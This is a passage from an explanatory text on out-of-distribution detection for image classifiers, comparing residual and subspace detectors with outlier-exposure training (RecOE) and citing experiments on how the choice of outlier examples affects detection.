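The numerator depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like, which nobody knows in advance. Computing the ratio therefore requires an assumption about those inputs, so the objection applies to every method that learns only from ID data. A detector's usefulness in practice depends on how often its assumption holds. Residual detectors rely on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs break patterns that familiar inputs follow. Nomikos and MacGregor's charts relied on it too and still caught batch 49, although a batch can break the usual pattern without being faulty.

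ID data also contain some information about which directions are relevant. PLUS chooses its directions without seeing any OOD images, and these directions improved near-OOD detection on seven networks. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument about irrelevant features. However, the gains over Mahalanobis++ were one to four points, much smaller than the ten or more that Li and colleagues obtained by using OOD features.

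No score computed from a network's features can separate an unfamiliar input from familiar ones if their features are indistinguishable, so a small residual does not prove that an input is familiar. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, pretraining on many classes generally helps but does not guarantee that the network learns the distinctions needed to detect a particular unfamiliar input.

### Training with example outliers

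Examples of unfamiliar inputs may supply the missing knowledge of what such inputs look like. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual images and on outliers that belong to none of its classes. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the residual with a method called RecOE.

RecOE learns two subspaces of the same dimension, one for ID features and one for outlier features. It scales each feature to length one and subtracts the mean of the group whose subspace it is using. If the columns of U_in and U_aux span the two subspaces, and z_in and z_aux are the feature after each centring, the squared residuals are

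E_in = ‖z_in − U_in U_inᵀ z_in‖² and E_aux = ‖z_aux − U_aux U_auxᵀ z_aux‖²

Training adjusts the backbone and both subspaces together. The loss rewards small residuals in a feature's own subspace and penalises residuals below a set margin in the other one. A further term discourages the subspaces from sharing directions. The score is E_aux − E_in, and a low value indicates an OOD input. This method can change the features themselves, unlike an ordinary PCA residual, so it can create a separation that the original network lacked.

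RecOE has to assume that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble the outliers. Suppose a typical ID image has residuals E_in = 0.1 and E_aux = 0.8, which give a score of 0.7, while a typical outlier has the reverse and scores −0.7. An input unlike either group might have a residual of 0.8 in both subspaces and so score 0. A detector using only the ID residual would rate this input as unfamiliar as the typical outlier, but RecOE places it halfway between the two groups. Shen and colleagues describe the outliers as a proxy for OOD data because the full range of OOD data is unavailable during training.

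Li and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of examples can matter a lot. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the third class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers. Detection improved for most kinds of new content but not for handwritten digits, and accuracy on known classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. RecOE uses a different loss, so it may avoid this drop in accuracy, but it depends on its outliers in the same way.

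Accidental novelty is also the easier case: deliberate attackers have defeated detectors built on feature statistics by altering inputs until their features look familiar.
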